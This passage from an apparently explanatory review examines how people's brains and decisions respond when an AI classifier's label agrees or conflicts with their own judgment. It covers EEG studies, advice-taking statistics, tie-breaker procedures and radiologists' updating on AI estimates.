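Humr and colleagues also cite a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Reversing the order of the two questions produced a difference of 15 percentage points. They argue that models based on classical probability cannot explain such order effects. This is true of models that treat the answers as fixed beforehand, but a classical model can explain the effects if answering about Clinton changes what comes to mind about Gore. It is still unclear which kind of model predicts new results with fewer adjustable parts, and a gap in total probability does not settle that question.

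## The brain's response to a matching or conflicting label

An examiner who keeps an answer after seeing a conflicting label may have weighed the label carefully or barely noticed it, and the final judgment is the same either way. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, gives some information about the processing between the label and the final judgment. It can show, to within tens of milliseconds, when the response to a conflicting label begins to differ from the response to a matching one, but it is poor at showing where in the brain a signal comes from.

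The voltages measured at the scalp arise when large groups of neurons are active together. They are usually only a few microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt), and other brain activity hides the response to any single label. Researchers therefore show a person many labels, align the recordings to the moment each label appeared, and average them. Activity unrelated to the labels tends to cancel out, leaving the event-related potential, or ERP. If the background varies by about 10 µV from trial to trial, the average of 100 trials varies by only about 1 µV, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Averaging also hides differences between trials, so a larger ERP after labels that conflict with the person's judgment could come from a slightly stronger response to all of them or a much stronger response to a few.

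### N2, P3 and the build-up to a decision

Researchers name the deflections in an ERP by their polarity and order. The N2 is a negative deflection about 200 to 350 ms after an event, strongest over the front and centre of the head. It is larger when something is unexpected or when two responses compete, as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue.

The P3 is a positive deflection that follows the N2. Its earlier part, the P3a, usually accompanies a shift of attention to something surprising. The later part, the P3b, is strongest towards the back of the head, and researchers link it to evaluating an event and updating what one holds in mind. Researchers usually produce a P3b with an oddball task, in which a person listens for an occasional high tone among many low ones. The high tones evoke a large P3b even though they don't correct a mistake or contradict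 a belief. A large P3b after a mismatch is therefore consistent with the person revising their opinion of the classifier, but it would also appear if mismatches were only uncommon and relevant to the task.

Another signal, the centro-parietal positivity (CPP), rises over the centre and back of the head while a person decides, and peaks around the time they respond. It rises faster when the evidence is stronger, so many researchers treat it as reflecting the running total of evidence in the drift-diffusion model.

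EEG research on automation began with machine errors that an observer could recognise. In *Learning from the slips of others* (de Visser and colleagues, 2018) and *Human or not human?* (Somon and colleagues, 2019), people monitored a machine on tasks with clear right answers. Its errors evoked a negative deflection and then a positive one, much like those that follow another person's errors. *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that people tracked an algorithm's errors in this way whether they collaborated with it or competed against it. Unlike these observers, an examiner who sees a mismatch knows there has been a mistake but not whether it was their own or the classifier's.

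### A simulated classifier that disagrees on a quarter of faces

*Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of people in this position. The journal eLife published the paper in December 2025 as a reviewed preprint, with three reviews and a provisional reply, and lists it as not revised. The editors called the study useful but its theoretical framework and experimental design incomplete.

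The researchers analysed data from 34 participants, who each judged 560 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half AI-generated. Participants had two seconds to press a key for "real" or "fake". A human icon then showed their answer, blue for "real" and yellow for "fake". After 300 ms, a robot icon appeared above it, showing the AI's answer in the same colour code. Both icons stayed for a second before the next trial.

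Participants believed that an AI system was judging the faces independently and might be wrong, but no classifier had examined them. In every block of 28 trials, the robot matched the participant's answer 21 times and contradicted it 7 times, in random order. After each block, participants rated the system's reliability from 0% to 100%, without ever learning the right answers. They gave no final judgment, so the experiment can show how the brain responds to disagreement but not whether disagreement would have changed anyone's mind.

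Participants were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Most preferred one answer, with 21 leaning towards "real" and 13 towards "fake". They gave their preferred answer 92 ms faster.

The EEG responses to matches and mismatches differed in a long cluster that covered all 64 electrodes. A stricter follow-up analysis divided this cluster into three time windows.

| Deflection | Window after the label | Largest difference at | Mismatch minus match | 95% interval |
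|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 200–360 ms | 292 ms | −1.34 µV | −2.48 to −0.09 |
| P3a | 404–536 ms | 460 ms | 1.83 µV | −0.15 to 4.19 |
| P3b | 532–752 ms | 700 ms | 3.08 µV | 1.14 to 4.94 |

Roeder and colleagues interpret the sequence as participants detecting a conflict, shifting their attention and updating their working memory. The researchers suggest that participants experienced the mismatch as a violation of trust.

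The P3b effect is the best supported of the three. It is the largest, its interval is well clear of zero, and the researchers say they expected a P3 after the label. The interval for the P3a includes zero, and the one for the N2 only just excludes it. The effect sizes are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured each difference at its peak, and noise partly determines when the peak occurs. Even so, the results make it unlikely that participants ignored the robot. Their brains responded differently to disagreement within about a third of a second, even though the disagreement had no consequences.

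### Rare labels and changing colours

Mismatches contradicted the participant's answer, but they were also a third as common as matches. In an oddball task, the rarer event would produce a larger P3b, and Roeder and colleagues compare their task to an oddball task in their reply to the reviewers. Changing the match rate would help separate the effect of rarity from that of disagreement. If the robot contradicted participants on half the trials, mismatches would be as common as matches. If it contradicted them on three-quarters, rarity would predict a larger P3b for matches, while conflict with the participant's answer would still predict a larger one for mismatches.

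The change in colour between icons might also contribute to the mismatch effect. Neither colour by itself can explain the effect, because blue and yellow robots each appeared in both conditions. But the robot icon repeated the colour that the human icon had shown 300 ms earlier in every match and showed the other colour in every mismatch, so even a participant who had forgotten what the colours meant would have seen a difference. Showing the person's answer as a word and the robot's as a symbol would remove this difference.

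One reviewer objected that the study had no condition without an AI, so the effects might have nothing to do with AI. Roeder and colleagues replied that they had considered such a condition but wanted to keep the session short, and that the earlier studies by de Visser and Somon had found similar responses to human and machine performance. Those findings are a good reason to expect a similar response when a human partner disagrees, and they also mean that the N2 and P3 cannot identify a form of trust specific to AI. A more useful control for the present question might be a robot that participants know chooses its colour at random. If the mismatch effect remained, it would be very unlikely to reflect a belief that the robot had judged the face.

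The long cluster also began 176 ms before the label appeared, when participants could not yet know whether the robot would agree with them. Their only clue, a slight one, was that each block contained exactly seven mismatches. The most likely explanations are technical. A cluster test can show that two conditions differ somewhere in a stretch of data, but not when the difference starts. The filters that EEG researchers use to remove very slow fluctuations can also spread an effect backwards in time. The stricter analysis found no difference before 200 ms, so the early start does not undermine the P3b, but it is a reason for caution about any effect that the paper reports close to the label's appearance.

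### Chance performance and uninformative labels

All three reviewers doubted that the task measured cooperation or trust. The robot's answer depended only on the participant's answer, so a mismatch between them gave no information about the face. One reviewer asked how participants were supposed to interpret a mismatch, and whether they realised that it was uninformative. Roeder and colleagues replied that accuracy matters less than participants' experience, as long as they believed the AI was genuine. This is a fair answer for a study of how people respond to what they believe is a classifier's disagreement. It does not help show whether people learn to trust a classifier to the right degree, because participants performed at chance and the robot was therefore also right only about half the time.

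Chance performance could also mean that some participants pressed keys without looking closely at the faces. In reply, the researchers cited earlier work in which people could not tell faces from the same collection apart. They also interviewed every participant after the experiment, asking among other things how they had judged the images and whether any of the AI's answers had surprised them. The researchers had the impression that everyone had taken the task seriously and had believed in the AI. They promised to analyse the interviews formally in a revised version, along with a questionnaire on trust in AI and further data on response times.

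Until those analyses appear, the evidence that participants were engaged is fairly weak. The researchers take faster responses with the preferred answer as a sign of engagement, but someone pressing keys out of habit would also give their usual answer faster. According to the methods section, the researchers chose the faces that earlier raters had identified most accurately. Attentive participants might have done better than chance on such faces, although the two-second deadline could have prevented it.

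The effect on the EEG results is hard to predict. A person who is guessing has little reason to be surprised when someone else answers differently, so the conflict response might be stronger on a task people can do. It might also be more selective, with a large response when a label contradicts a confident answer and a small one when it contradicts a guess. The experiment could not test this because participants did not rate their confidence in each answer. Roeder and colleagues say such ratings would be desirable.

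### Does the earlier judgment change the response to a mismatch?

The mismatch effect differed depending on whether the person had first judged the item "fake" or "real". After a "fake" judgment, mismatches produced a more negative response than matches at 360 ms (−1.74 µV, with an interval from −2.99 to −0.49), but the two barely differed at 484 ms (0.07 µV, from −0.80 to 1.09). After a "real" judgment, they did not differ reliably at 360 ms (0.71 µV, from −0.77 to 2.04), but mismatches produced a clearly more positive response at 484 ms (2.36 µV, from 1.13 to 3.76). Roeder and colleagues conclude that a person's earlier decision affects how the brain processes the AI's answer, with an early conflict response after "fake" and a later one after "real".

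A simpler reading goes beyond the paper's own analysis and needs only some algebra. Let y(judgment, label) be the average response in each of the four conditions. The mismatch effect after "fake" is y(fake, real) − y(fake, fake), and the mismatch effect after "real" is y(real, fake) − y(real, real). The interaction that the researchers tested is the difference between these two effects:

[y(fake, real) − y(fake, fake)] − [y(real, fake) − y(real, real)]

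= [y(fake, real) + y(real, real)] − [y(fake, fake) + y(real, fake)].

In the second line, the first bracket contains both conditions in which the robot's label was "real", and the second contains both in which it was "fake". The interaction between judgment and match is therefore the same quantity as the main effect of the label. This is true of any experiment with two categories, because the judgment and the label together determine whether there is a match. The paper's weights for its interaction test (−1, 1, 1 and −1) also subtract the responses to one label from the responses to the other.

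The reported amplitudes can be written in terms of M, the average mismatch effect, and D, the extra response to a "fake" label compared with a "real" one. After a "real" judgment, the "fake" label is the mismatch, so the measured effect is M + D. After a "fake" judgment, the "fake" label is the match, so the effect is M − D.

| | 360 ms | 484 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch effect after "real" (M + D) | 0.71 µV | 2.36 µV |
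| Mismatch effect after "fake" (M − D) | −1.74 µV | 0.07 µV |
| Average mismatch effect (M) | −0.5 µV | 1.2 µV |
| Extra response to a "fake" label (D) | 1.2 µV | 1.1 µV |

The last two rows are approximate because the researchers used averages that leave out the most extreme participants, and such averages do not add up exactly. But D is nearly the same at both times. The apparent early response after one judgment and late response after the other can be described as a single mismatch effect, which changes from negative to positive, plus a steady positive response of just over 1 µV to the "fake" label. Under this description, the person's earlier judgment need not have altered either effect.

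A stronger positive response to "fake" could have several causes. A yellow robot may stand out more than a blue one on a grey screen, or being told that a face is fake may be more arresting than being told it is real. The paper describes swapping the response keys between participants but always gives blue as "real" and yellow as "fake". Swapping the colours for half the participants would separate the effect of colour from that of meaning.

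Reanalyzing the four averages cannot show whether the judgment changes the response to a mismatch or the two labels evoke different responses, because both interpretations describe the same number. A task with three categories, such as real, edited and wholly synthetic faces, could separate them. Each label would then contradict two different judgments, so researchers could estimate the label's effect separately from the judgment's.

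This objection does not apply to the average mismatch effect. Differences between the labels alone, or between the judgments alone, cancel out when the two kinds of mismatch are weighted equally and so are the two kinds of match. The average then reflects only how the label relates to the judgment, but mismatches also involve a change of colour and are rarer than matches, and both differences could still contribute to the effect.

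### Response bias

Responses to mismatches also varied with participants' bias towards "real" or "fake", which Roeder and colleagues scored from −1 (always "real") to +1 (always "fake"). The higher the score, the more negative the difference in response between mismatch and match at the front of the head, and the more positive at the back. The researchers suggest that a person's bias affects the early detection of conflict when the AI disagrees, and a later confirmation of belief when it agrees.

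The timing does not support the first half of this account. In the analysis of mismatches alone, the link with bias appeared mainly between 188 ms before the label and 132 ms after it. Activity before the label cannot be a response to its content, and 132 ms is earlier than the usual N2. In the combined analysis, the early effect starts 96 ms before the label according to the results section, but 96 ms after it according to the discussion section. A more natural explanation for the early effect is a lingering difference in how people with different biases had made their own answer or responded to the human icon.

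The opposite results at the front and back of the head are also weaker evidence for two processes than they may seem, because a single source in the brain can produce both. The researchers measured the voltage at each electrode against the average of all the electrodes. This common practice forces the voltages across the scalp to sum to zero at each moment, so when one region becomes more positive, others have to become more negative.

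A person's bias also determines how often they see each label. Someone who answers "fake" to 70% of the 560 faces gets 98 mismatches after "fake" and 42 after "real", and sees the "fake" label on 60% of all trials. Someone with the opposite bias sees it on 40%. Rarer events tend to produce a larger P3, so a difference between the two people might reflect how often they saw each label as much as how they interpreted it. Showing everyone the two labels equally often would remove the difference in frequency, but the match rate would then have to differ after "fake" and "real" answers.

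### A link with reliability ratings before the label

Even before the robot appeared, while participants were still looking at the face, the size of their EEG response varied with how much their rating of the AI's reliability changed from one block to the next. At one frontal electrode, 520 ms before the label (220 ms before the key press), the correlation was positive for 25 participants and negative for 9. Roeder and colleagues suggest that people drew on confidence in their own decisions when they rated the AI.

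The design makes this more plausible than it first sounds. Every block contained exactly 21 matches and 7 mismatches, so a participant who rated the AI purely by how often it agreed would have had no reason to change the rating at all. Something else must have moved the slider. It could have been confidence, but it could also have been a memorable mismatch, a run of mismatches near the end of a block, or mere imprecision in using the scale. (The same group has modelled these ratings in a separate paper.)

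The correlation could also come from changes over time. Ratings may change more in the early blocks, while participants are still forming an opinion, and EEG responses may change over two hours as people get tired or used to the task. Together, these trends would produce a correlation even if confidence had no influence on trust. Each participant gave one rating per block, and so supplied only about twenty changes in rating, however many trials the EEG analysis contained.

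According to the paper, the link was strongest on trials where the person answered "real" and the robot agreed. The response came half a second before the robot's answer appeared, so the robot's agreement cannot have contributed to it. Matches were three times as common as mismatches, so the researchers could estimate the link more precisely on matching trials, which may fully explain the difference.

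The researchers had tentatively expected reliability ratings to be related to the P3 after the label, and response bias to the CPP before the answer, but they found the reverse. They describe these analyses as more exploratory than the search for a CPP and a P3. The pattern may be real, but it needs to be replicated with a confidence rating on every trial. If confidence explains it, the EEG response should vary with those ratings, and the ratings should predict changes in perceived reliability.

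The CPP was larger before "fake" answers than before "real" ones, from 428 to 112 ms before the key press. Roeder and colleagues infer that people needed more accumulated evidence to call a face fake. They also speculate that the signal might reflect the undecided mental state proposed by the quantum account of judgment. Ordinary evidence accumulation would produce the same rise before a response, so the recording does not favour the quantum account over the drift-diffusion model.

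### Labels that conflict with the true source of a face

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of conflict, between a caption and the true source of a face. Its 30 participants saw 240 faces, half of them AI-generated, for four seconds each. Each face had a small caption reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or no caption. The captions were wrong as often as they were right. Participants rated how far they agreed that AI had helped to create the image only after the face had disappeared, so a caption could not contradict an answer they had already given.

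The researchers report that people first register that there is a label, then re-evaluate the face if the label conflicts with it. The N2 was 0.19 µV larger for faces with a correct caption than for faces without one (95% interval from −0.03 to 0.40). The P3 was 0.17 µV larger for faces with a wrong caption than for faces without one (from −0.02 to 0.36). Both intervals include zero. The claim about conflict requires comparing wrong captions directly with correct ones, which neither result does. A wrong caption can differ more clearly from no caption than a correct one does, even if wrong and correct captions don't differ reliably from each other.

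The researchers also probably measured the P3 too early, on most trials, to capture a response to a conflict between the face and the caption. They measured it from 300 to 500 ms after the two appeared together. The caption was in the bottom-right corner, so participants had to move their eyes away from the centre of the face to read it. An eye movement typically takes about 200 ms to begin, which leaves little time to read the words and compare them with the face, although some participants may have looked at the corner first.

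People can respond to a conflict between a label and a face's true source only if something about the face reveals that source. Roeder and colleagues may have made this possible by selecting AI-generated faces that online raters reliably judged to look artificial, so that a "human" label would conflict with how the face looked. Yet the ERPs to AI-generated and real faces did not differ (the estimated P3 difference was −0.04 µV). Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) did find ERP differences in 30 people who saw 440 real and AI-generated faces, even though people were poor at recognising the artificial ones. It is therefore uncertain whether the brain registers differences between such faces that people do not use in their answers. Such differences could not have caused the mismatch effect in the experiment by Roeder and colleagues, because the program chose each label without regard to whether the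 face was real.

The P3 effect was 0.17 µV in Mitrevska and colleagues' study and 3.08 µV in Roeder and colleagues' study, where participants committed to an answer first. That commitment may not explain the gap, because the studies also differed in other ways. Roeder and colleagues measured the difference at its peak, while Mitrevska and colleagues averaged the response over seven electrodes and 200 ms and used a stronger filter against slow activity, which also removes part of the P3. Mismatches with the robot were rare in Roeder and colleagues' study, whereas wrong captions were as common as right ones in Mitrevska and colleagues' study. This difference in rarity might account for much of the gap.

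Neither study tested how recording a judgment first affects the brain's response to the label. A test would need to show people the same labels, equally often, with and without having them answer first. If committing to an answer matters, a label that contradicts an answer the person has just recorded should evoke a larger response than one that contradicts an unstated impression. Researchers would need to infer that impression without making the person commit to it, for example by using faces that nearly everyone judges alike.

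### Reading confidence from EEG

Other researchers hope to use EEG recorded before a person answers to estimate how good the decision is. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), people in a virtual-reality drone task decided whether objects on the ground were targets while a coloured marker showed how the AI had classified each object. The researchers then simulated teams by combining individual recordings. When visibility was poor and the AI was wrong, a majority vote of eight people was right 42.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by stated confidence raised accuracy to 54.4%, and using scores derived from EEG raised it to 68.3%. The best individual in a team still did better, at 82.6%.

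These figures suggest that after a wrong label, a person's brain activity may contain information about the object that is not reflected in their answer. This would fit the finding that making a choice affects how people use later evidence more than how accurately they register it. However, no real team used the system, and the study had few participants, which millions of simulated decisions do not make up for. In the trials with wrong AI opinions, the EEG scores correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.24). Since higher scores tended to go with wrong answers, it is unclear in what sense they measured confidence.

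Attempts to measure trust with EEG are at an early stage. *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception* (2025) reports only moderate success in predicting whether people trusted an AI too much, too little or about right, with scores of 53–55% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. In *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) propose measuring trust indirectly, through signals of attention and working memory.

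The drone experiments used label-first procedures, in which people saw the AI's opinion before they answered. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 17 people, varied how soon the opinion arrived. When the opinion was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with a fast AI and 61.1% with a slow one. The researchers suggest that the delay gave people time to form their own impression. But the slow AI was also more accurate overall, which gave participants another reason to treat its opinions differently, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of forming an impression first from the effect of the AI's track record.

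## When the label disagrees: keeping or changing the first judgment

Participants in Roeder and colleagues' EEG experiment could not change their answers after a mismatch. Psychologists studied how people revise an answer in response to someone else's long before automated classifiers existed. Most of these studies used numerical estimates, which people can also move part of the way toward the other person's answer.

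People who learn someone else's estimate usually move towards it, but not far. Researchers call this advice discounting, and measure it with the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who puts the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at 20%, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 26% has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it, and a negative weight means that they moved away from it. In their review of earlier work, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put the average weight at about 0.3, and report that 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well meant.

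An even split is best only when the two estimates are about equally accurate. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is

w = s² / (s² + t²),

where s is the typical size of the person's errors and t the typical size of the adviser's. When the AI's errors are half as large as the pathologist's, the advice deserves a weight of 0.8.

People can't compromise between labels such as "same" and "different", though their confidence can change by degrees. On each mismatch, they either keep their first judgment, which gives the AI's label a weight of 0, or switch, which gives it a weight of 1. The label's average weight over many mismatches is therefore the share on which people switched.

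### How often people adopt right and wrong labels

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets to see how people resolve disagreements between their own judgment and an AI's. The data contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists and endoscopists judged medical images, and other participants judged deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews or whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, and it disagreed with people's own judgments in about a third of cases.

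People adopted the label only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. When it was wrong and they were right, they adopted it 20% of the time and kept their own answer otherwise.

When the label disagreed with the person's first judgment, the label was more often right (21% of all cases) than wrong (13%). That makes 34 disagreements in 100 cases (the total differs from a third because of rounding). The table shows how many of them would end with the right answer under different rules. In the third row, a second person who has not seen the label decides the case.

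| Rule for a mismatch | Right when the label is right (21 cases) | Right when the label is wrong (13 cases) | Total right out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first judgment | 0 | 13 | 13 (38%) |
| What people did | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 (52%) |
| A second person decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 (62%) |
| Always follow the label | 21 | 0 | 21 (62%) |

People did better than if they had never switched to the label, but worse than if they had always switched. Compared with always following the label, they avoided 10.4 wrong answers and missed 13.9 right ones. Their reluctance to switch would have made sense if accepting a wrong label did at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a particular medical or legal decision, but nothing in the data suggests that people were weighing the harms this way.

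Signal detection theory can separate reluctance from an inability to tell good labels from bad. Berger and colleagues count adopting a right label as a hit and adopting a wrong one as a false alarm. With the pooled rates, discrimination is

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43,

and the criterion is

c = −½ [z(0.34) + z(0.20)] ≈ 0.63.

A positive c means a tendency to reject labels. The d′ is low, a fifth of the 2.1 that the two examiners in the earlier example had when comparing faces. (Both values are rough, because they come from averages over very different tasks.)

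A person this poor at telling right labels from wrong ones cannot do much better than follow every label. With 21 right labels for every 13 wrong ones, the best criterion would have them adopt about 91% of the right labels and 82% of the wrong ones. They would then get 21.5 of the 34 mismatches right, half a case more than by always switching. People lost accuracy mostly by switching too rarely, but someone who switched often enough to correct this would also accept most of the classifier's errors. To catch those errors, a reviewer needs to get better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

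### Where the first judgments came from

These percentages describe people who "kept" or "changed" an answer, but people recorded an answer and then saw a label on the same trial in only three of the ten datasets (deepfakes, rearrest and one set of skin lesions). In another three (the remaining skin lesions and two groups of endoscopists), people judged every image without the AI and then again with it in a later phase or session. An endoscopist who ignores the labels but answers one video in ten differently on a second viewing will then appear to adopt 10% of conflicting labels.

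The other four datasets, on headlines, hotel reviews, and beer and book reviews, compared separate groups of people, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often the label changed someone's mind. If 40% of an unaided control group disagree with the label on an item, but only 30% of the people who saw the label do, then the label apparently changed the minds of 10 out of every 40 people who would have disagreed. The researchers would set the adoption rate at 25%.

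This estimate is reasonable for a group, but two of its rules distort the average. If everyone in the control group agreed with the label, the researchers set the rate to zero, which lowers the average by counting an item on which nobody could have switched as a refusal to switch. They also used zero when people who saw the label moved away from it. This raises the average because it removes chance movements away from the label but keeps chance movements towards it.

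Some of the labels counted as wrong also didn't contradict anyone. In the headline experiment, an older version of ChatGPT answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. A person who correctly believed such a headline and kept believing it would count as having rejected a wrong label, so the 80% is probably somewhat too high. The general pattern is more secure than the exact figures, since Berger and colleagues found it in every dataset, including those that recorded both answers on one trial.

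### Letting a second person break the tie

In the procedure in the third row of the table, nobody is asked to reconsider their judgment. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the label, and that person's answer is final. Berger and colleagues call this a hybrid confirmation tree.

If h and a are again the accuracies of a person and the label, and everyone's errors are independent, the probability that the final answer is right is

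ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the label are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the label is wrong, and the tie-breaker sides with the first person. In the third, the first person is wrong, the label is right, and the tie-breaker sides with the label. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and a classifier, except that the second person votes only when the first person and the label disagree.

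With the earlier accuracies of 85% for people and 95% for the classifier, the first person and the classifier agree on the right answer in 8,075 of 10,000 cases. They disagree in 1,850 cases, and the tie-breaker gets 85% of those right, or about 1,573. This gives 9,648 right answers in total, compared with 9,500 for always following the label. If the first person instead resolved each disagreement as people did in the ten datasets, adopting 34% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, the total would be about 8,900.

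The formula also shows when the procedure is worth having. Two people can outvote the label, so it beats the label alone only if two people who agree are more reliable than the label:

(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a).

For people who are right 85% of the time, the left side is about 32, which is above the classifier's 19. If the classifier is right 87% of the time, people need to be right at least 72% of the time.

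In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the label was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. Evidently, the items the AI got wrong tended to be ones that people got wrong too, even though the first person had got them right.

Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, were barely better at telling right labels from wrong ones than people weighing a label against their own answer. They sided with 71% of right labels and 53% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.48, compared with 0.43. They were much less reluctant to side with the label, as the criterion fell from 0.63 to −0.31. Berger and colleagues say people with advice fall short because of both poor discrimination and reluctance, but reluctance accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two procedures.

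Across all ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the label (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from almost nothing for beer reviews to nearly 7 points for hotel reviews. More than half of the pooled cases come from the rearrest data, where the advantage was 5.8 points. Giving each dataset equal weight lowers the average to about 3.4 points, close to the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

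Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-breaker by combining judgments that people had made without AI in every possible pair, with one person as the first judge and the other as the tie-breaker. In practice, a tie-breaker who is called in only after a disagreement knows that the case is disputed, which might make them look more carefully or guess what the AI had answered.

The second opinion also takes time. Tie-breaks were needed in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists (22% according to the paper's text, which gives this as the minimum) and in up to 49% for hotel reviews. Organisations can limit the extra time by reserving their best people for tie-breaks. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, the procedure was more accurate than showing the first person the label, by 17 points if the first person was from the least accurate third and by 5.6 points if the first person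 was among the most accurate. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, the procedure was 1 to 3 points less accurate than showing the label.

The tie-breaker procedure did worst on the hotel reviews, where people had to spot reviews written to deceive. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula predicts about 69% accuracy for the procedure, far below the AI alone, because the tie-breaker's accuracy is close to chance. The procedure still beat people who saw only the AI's label. Of the 16 conditions across four datasets that gave people more information about the AI, it lost to people in three.

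When the AI was wrong, the procedure gave the correct answer about 12 points less often than people who saw the label and 17 points less often than unaided people. When the first person correctly contradicted the AI, the tie-breaker overruled them more than half the time. The procedure will therefore help an organisation that cares mostly about average accuracy, but it could hurt one that employs people to catch the AI's mistakes.

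### Confidence, and not knowing how good the label is

Confidence in an answer is the most obvious reason to keep it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In an exploratory analysis, each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 0.58 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). At this rate, someone who adopts 60% of conflicting answers at a confidence of 2 would adopt about 47% at 3, 34% at 4 and 23% at 5.

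Before seeing the AI's answers, participants solved only 37% of the puzzles, yet they rated their confidence at 3.7 on average on a five-point scale. That rating is not strictly overconfident, because the scale does not measure probability. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they still solved only 50% after seeing its answers. Keeping confident answers makes sense if they are more often right, but people who were wrong on most puzzles had little reason to reject so many answers from a better solver.

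The odds ratio does not prove that confidence caused people to keep their answers, because Cohen and colleagues did not manipulate confidence. People who are generally sure of themselves may also be generally stubborn. Rollwage and colleagues' experiments with moving dots are better evidence of a causal role because they raised confidence without raising accuracy, though the task had no labels. Similarly, Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident without AI, or had more years of experience, relied on it slightly less.

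People may also keep their answers because they don't know how reliable the label is. In the hotel-review data, the tie-breaker procedure was 6.7 points more accurate than people who saw only a label, but 6.0 points less accurate than people who also saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. Both comparisons use the same unaided judgments for the tie-breaker procedure, so the statement must have raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points. People could barely do this task themselves, and they followed the AI much more often once they knew it was good.

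That can't be the whole explanation. Participants in both the puzzle experiment and the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues knew the AI's approximate accuracy, yet they still performed much worse than the AI did alone.

### Being seen to switch

In a workplace, changing an answer can also affect what observers think of the worker. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. A human resources specialist would review their results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay.

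Some workers learned that a specialist would see only their final accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The second group switched to the AI's answer less often (26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4%, compared with 79.1%).

Workers who expected scrutiny spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. They also got no better at deciding when to switch. Because accuracy fell so much, most of the switches they gave up must have been ones that would have corrected a mistake.

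To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also disclose how much they had used the AI. They apparently feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record did not reduce the effect.

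The fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate others, they marked people down for using the AI, even though their own pay depended on picking someone accurate. Adopting three recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Workers switched about a seventh less often when others could see them do it, but they kept most of their first answers even when nobody could. Concern for their image therefore made them more reluctant to switch, but it was not the main reason they kept their answers. This concern is a particular problem for judge-first procedures because recording the first judgment makes a switch visible. If a person sees the label before answering, a supervisor cannot tell from the final answer whether the person adopted the label or already agreed with it.

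### Radiologists and evidence counted twice

In the studies so far, people gave labels too little weight. An experiment with 227 radiologists suggests that people can adjust their judgments too little, too much, or even in the wrong direction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had the radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers used the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

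The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to them, by 18% of the distance on average, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. An ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates would have been more accurate than either alone, so the radiologists had useful information but did not combine it well with the AI's estimates.

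To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared assessments that the same radiologist made of the same patient with and without AI, and fitted the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's output if the patient has the condition, divided by its probability if the patient does not. It measures how strongly the output points to the condition. If a radiologist reasons correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio takes into account what the radiologist already knows. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

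Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI's output is nine times as probable if the patient has the condition as if the patient doesn't. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should raise their estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, they raise it to only 34% and would still answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

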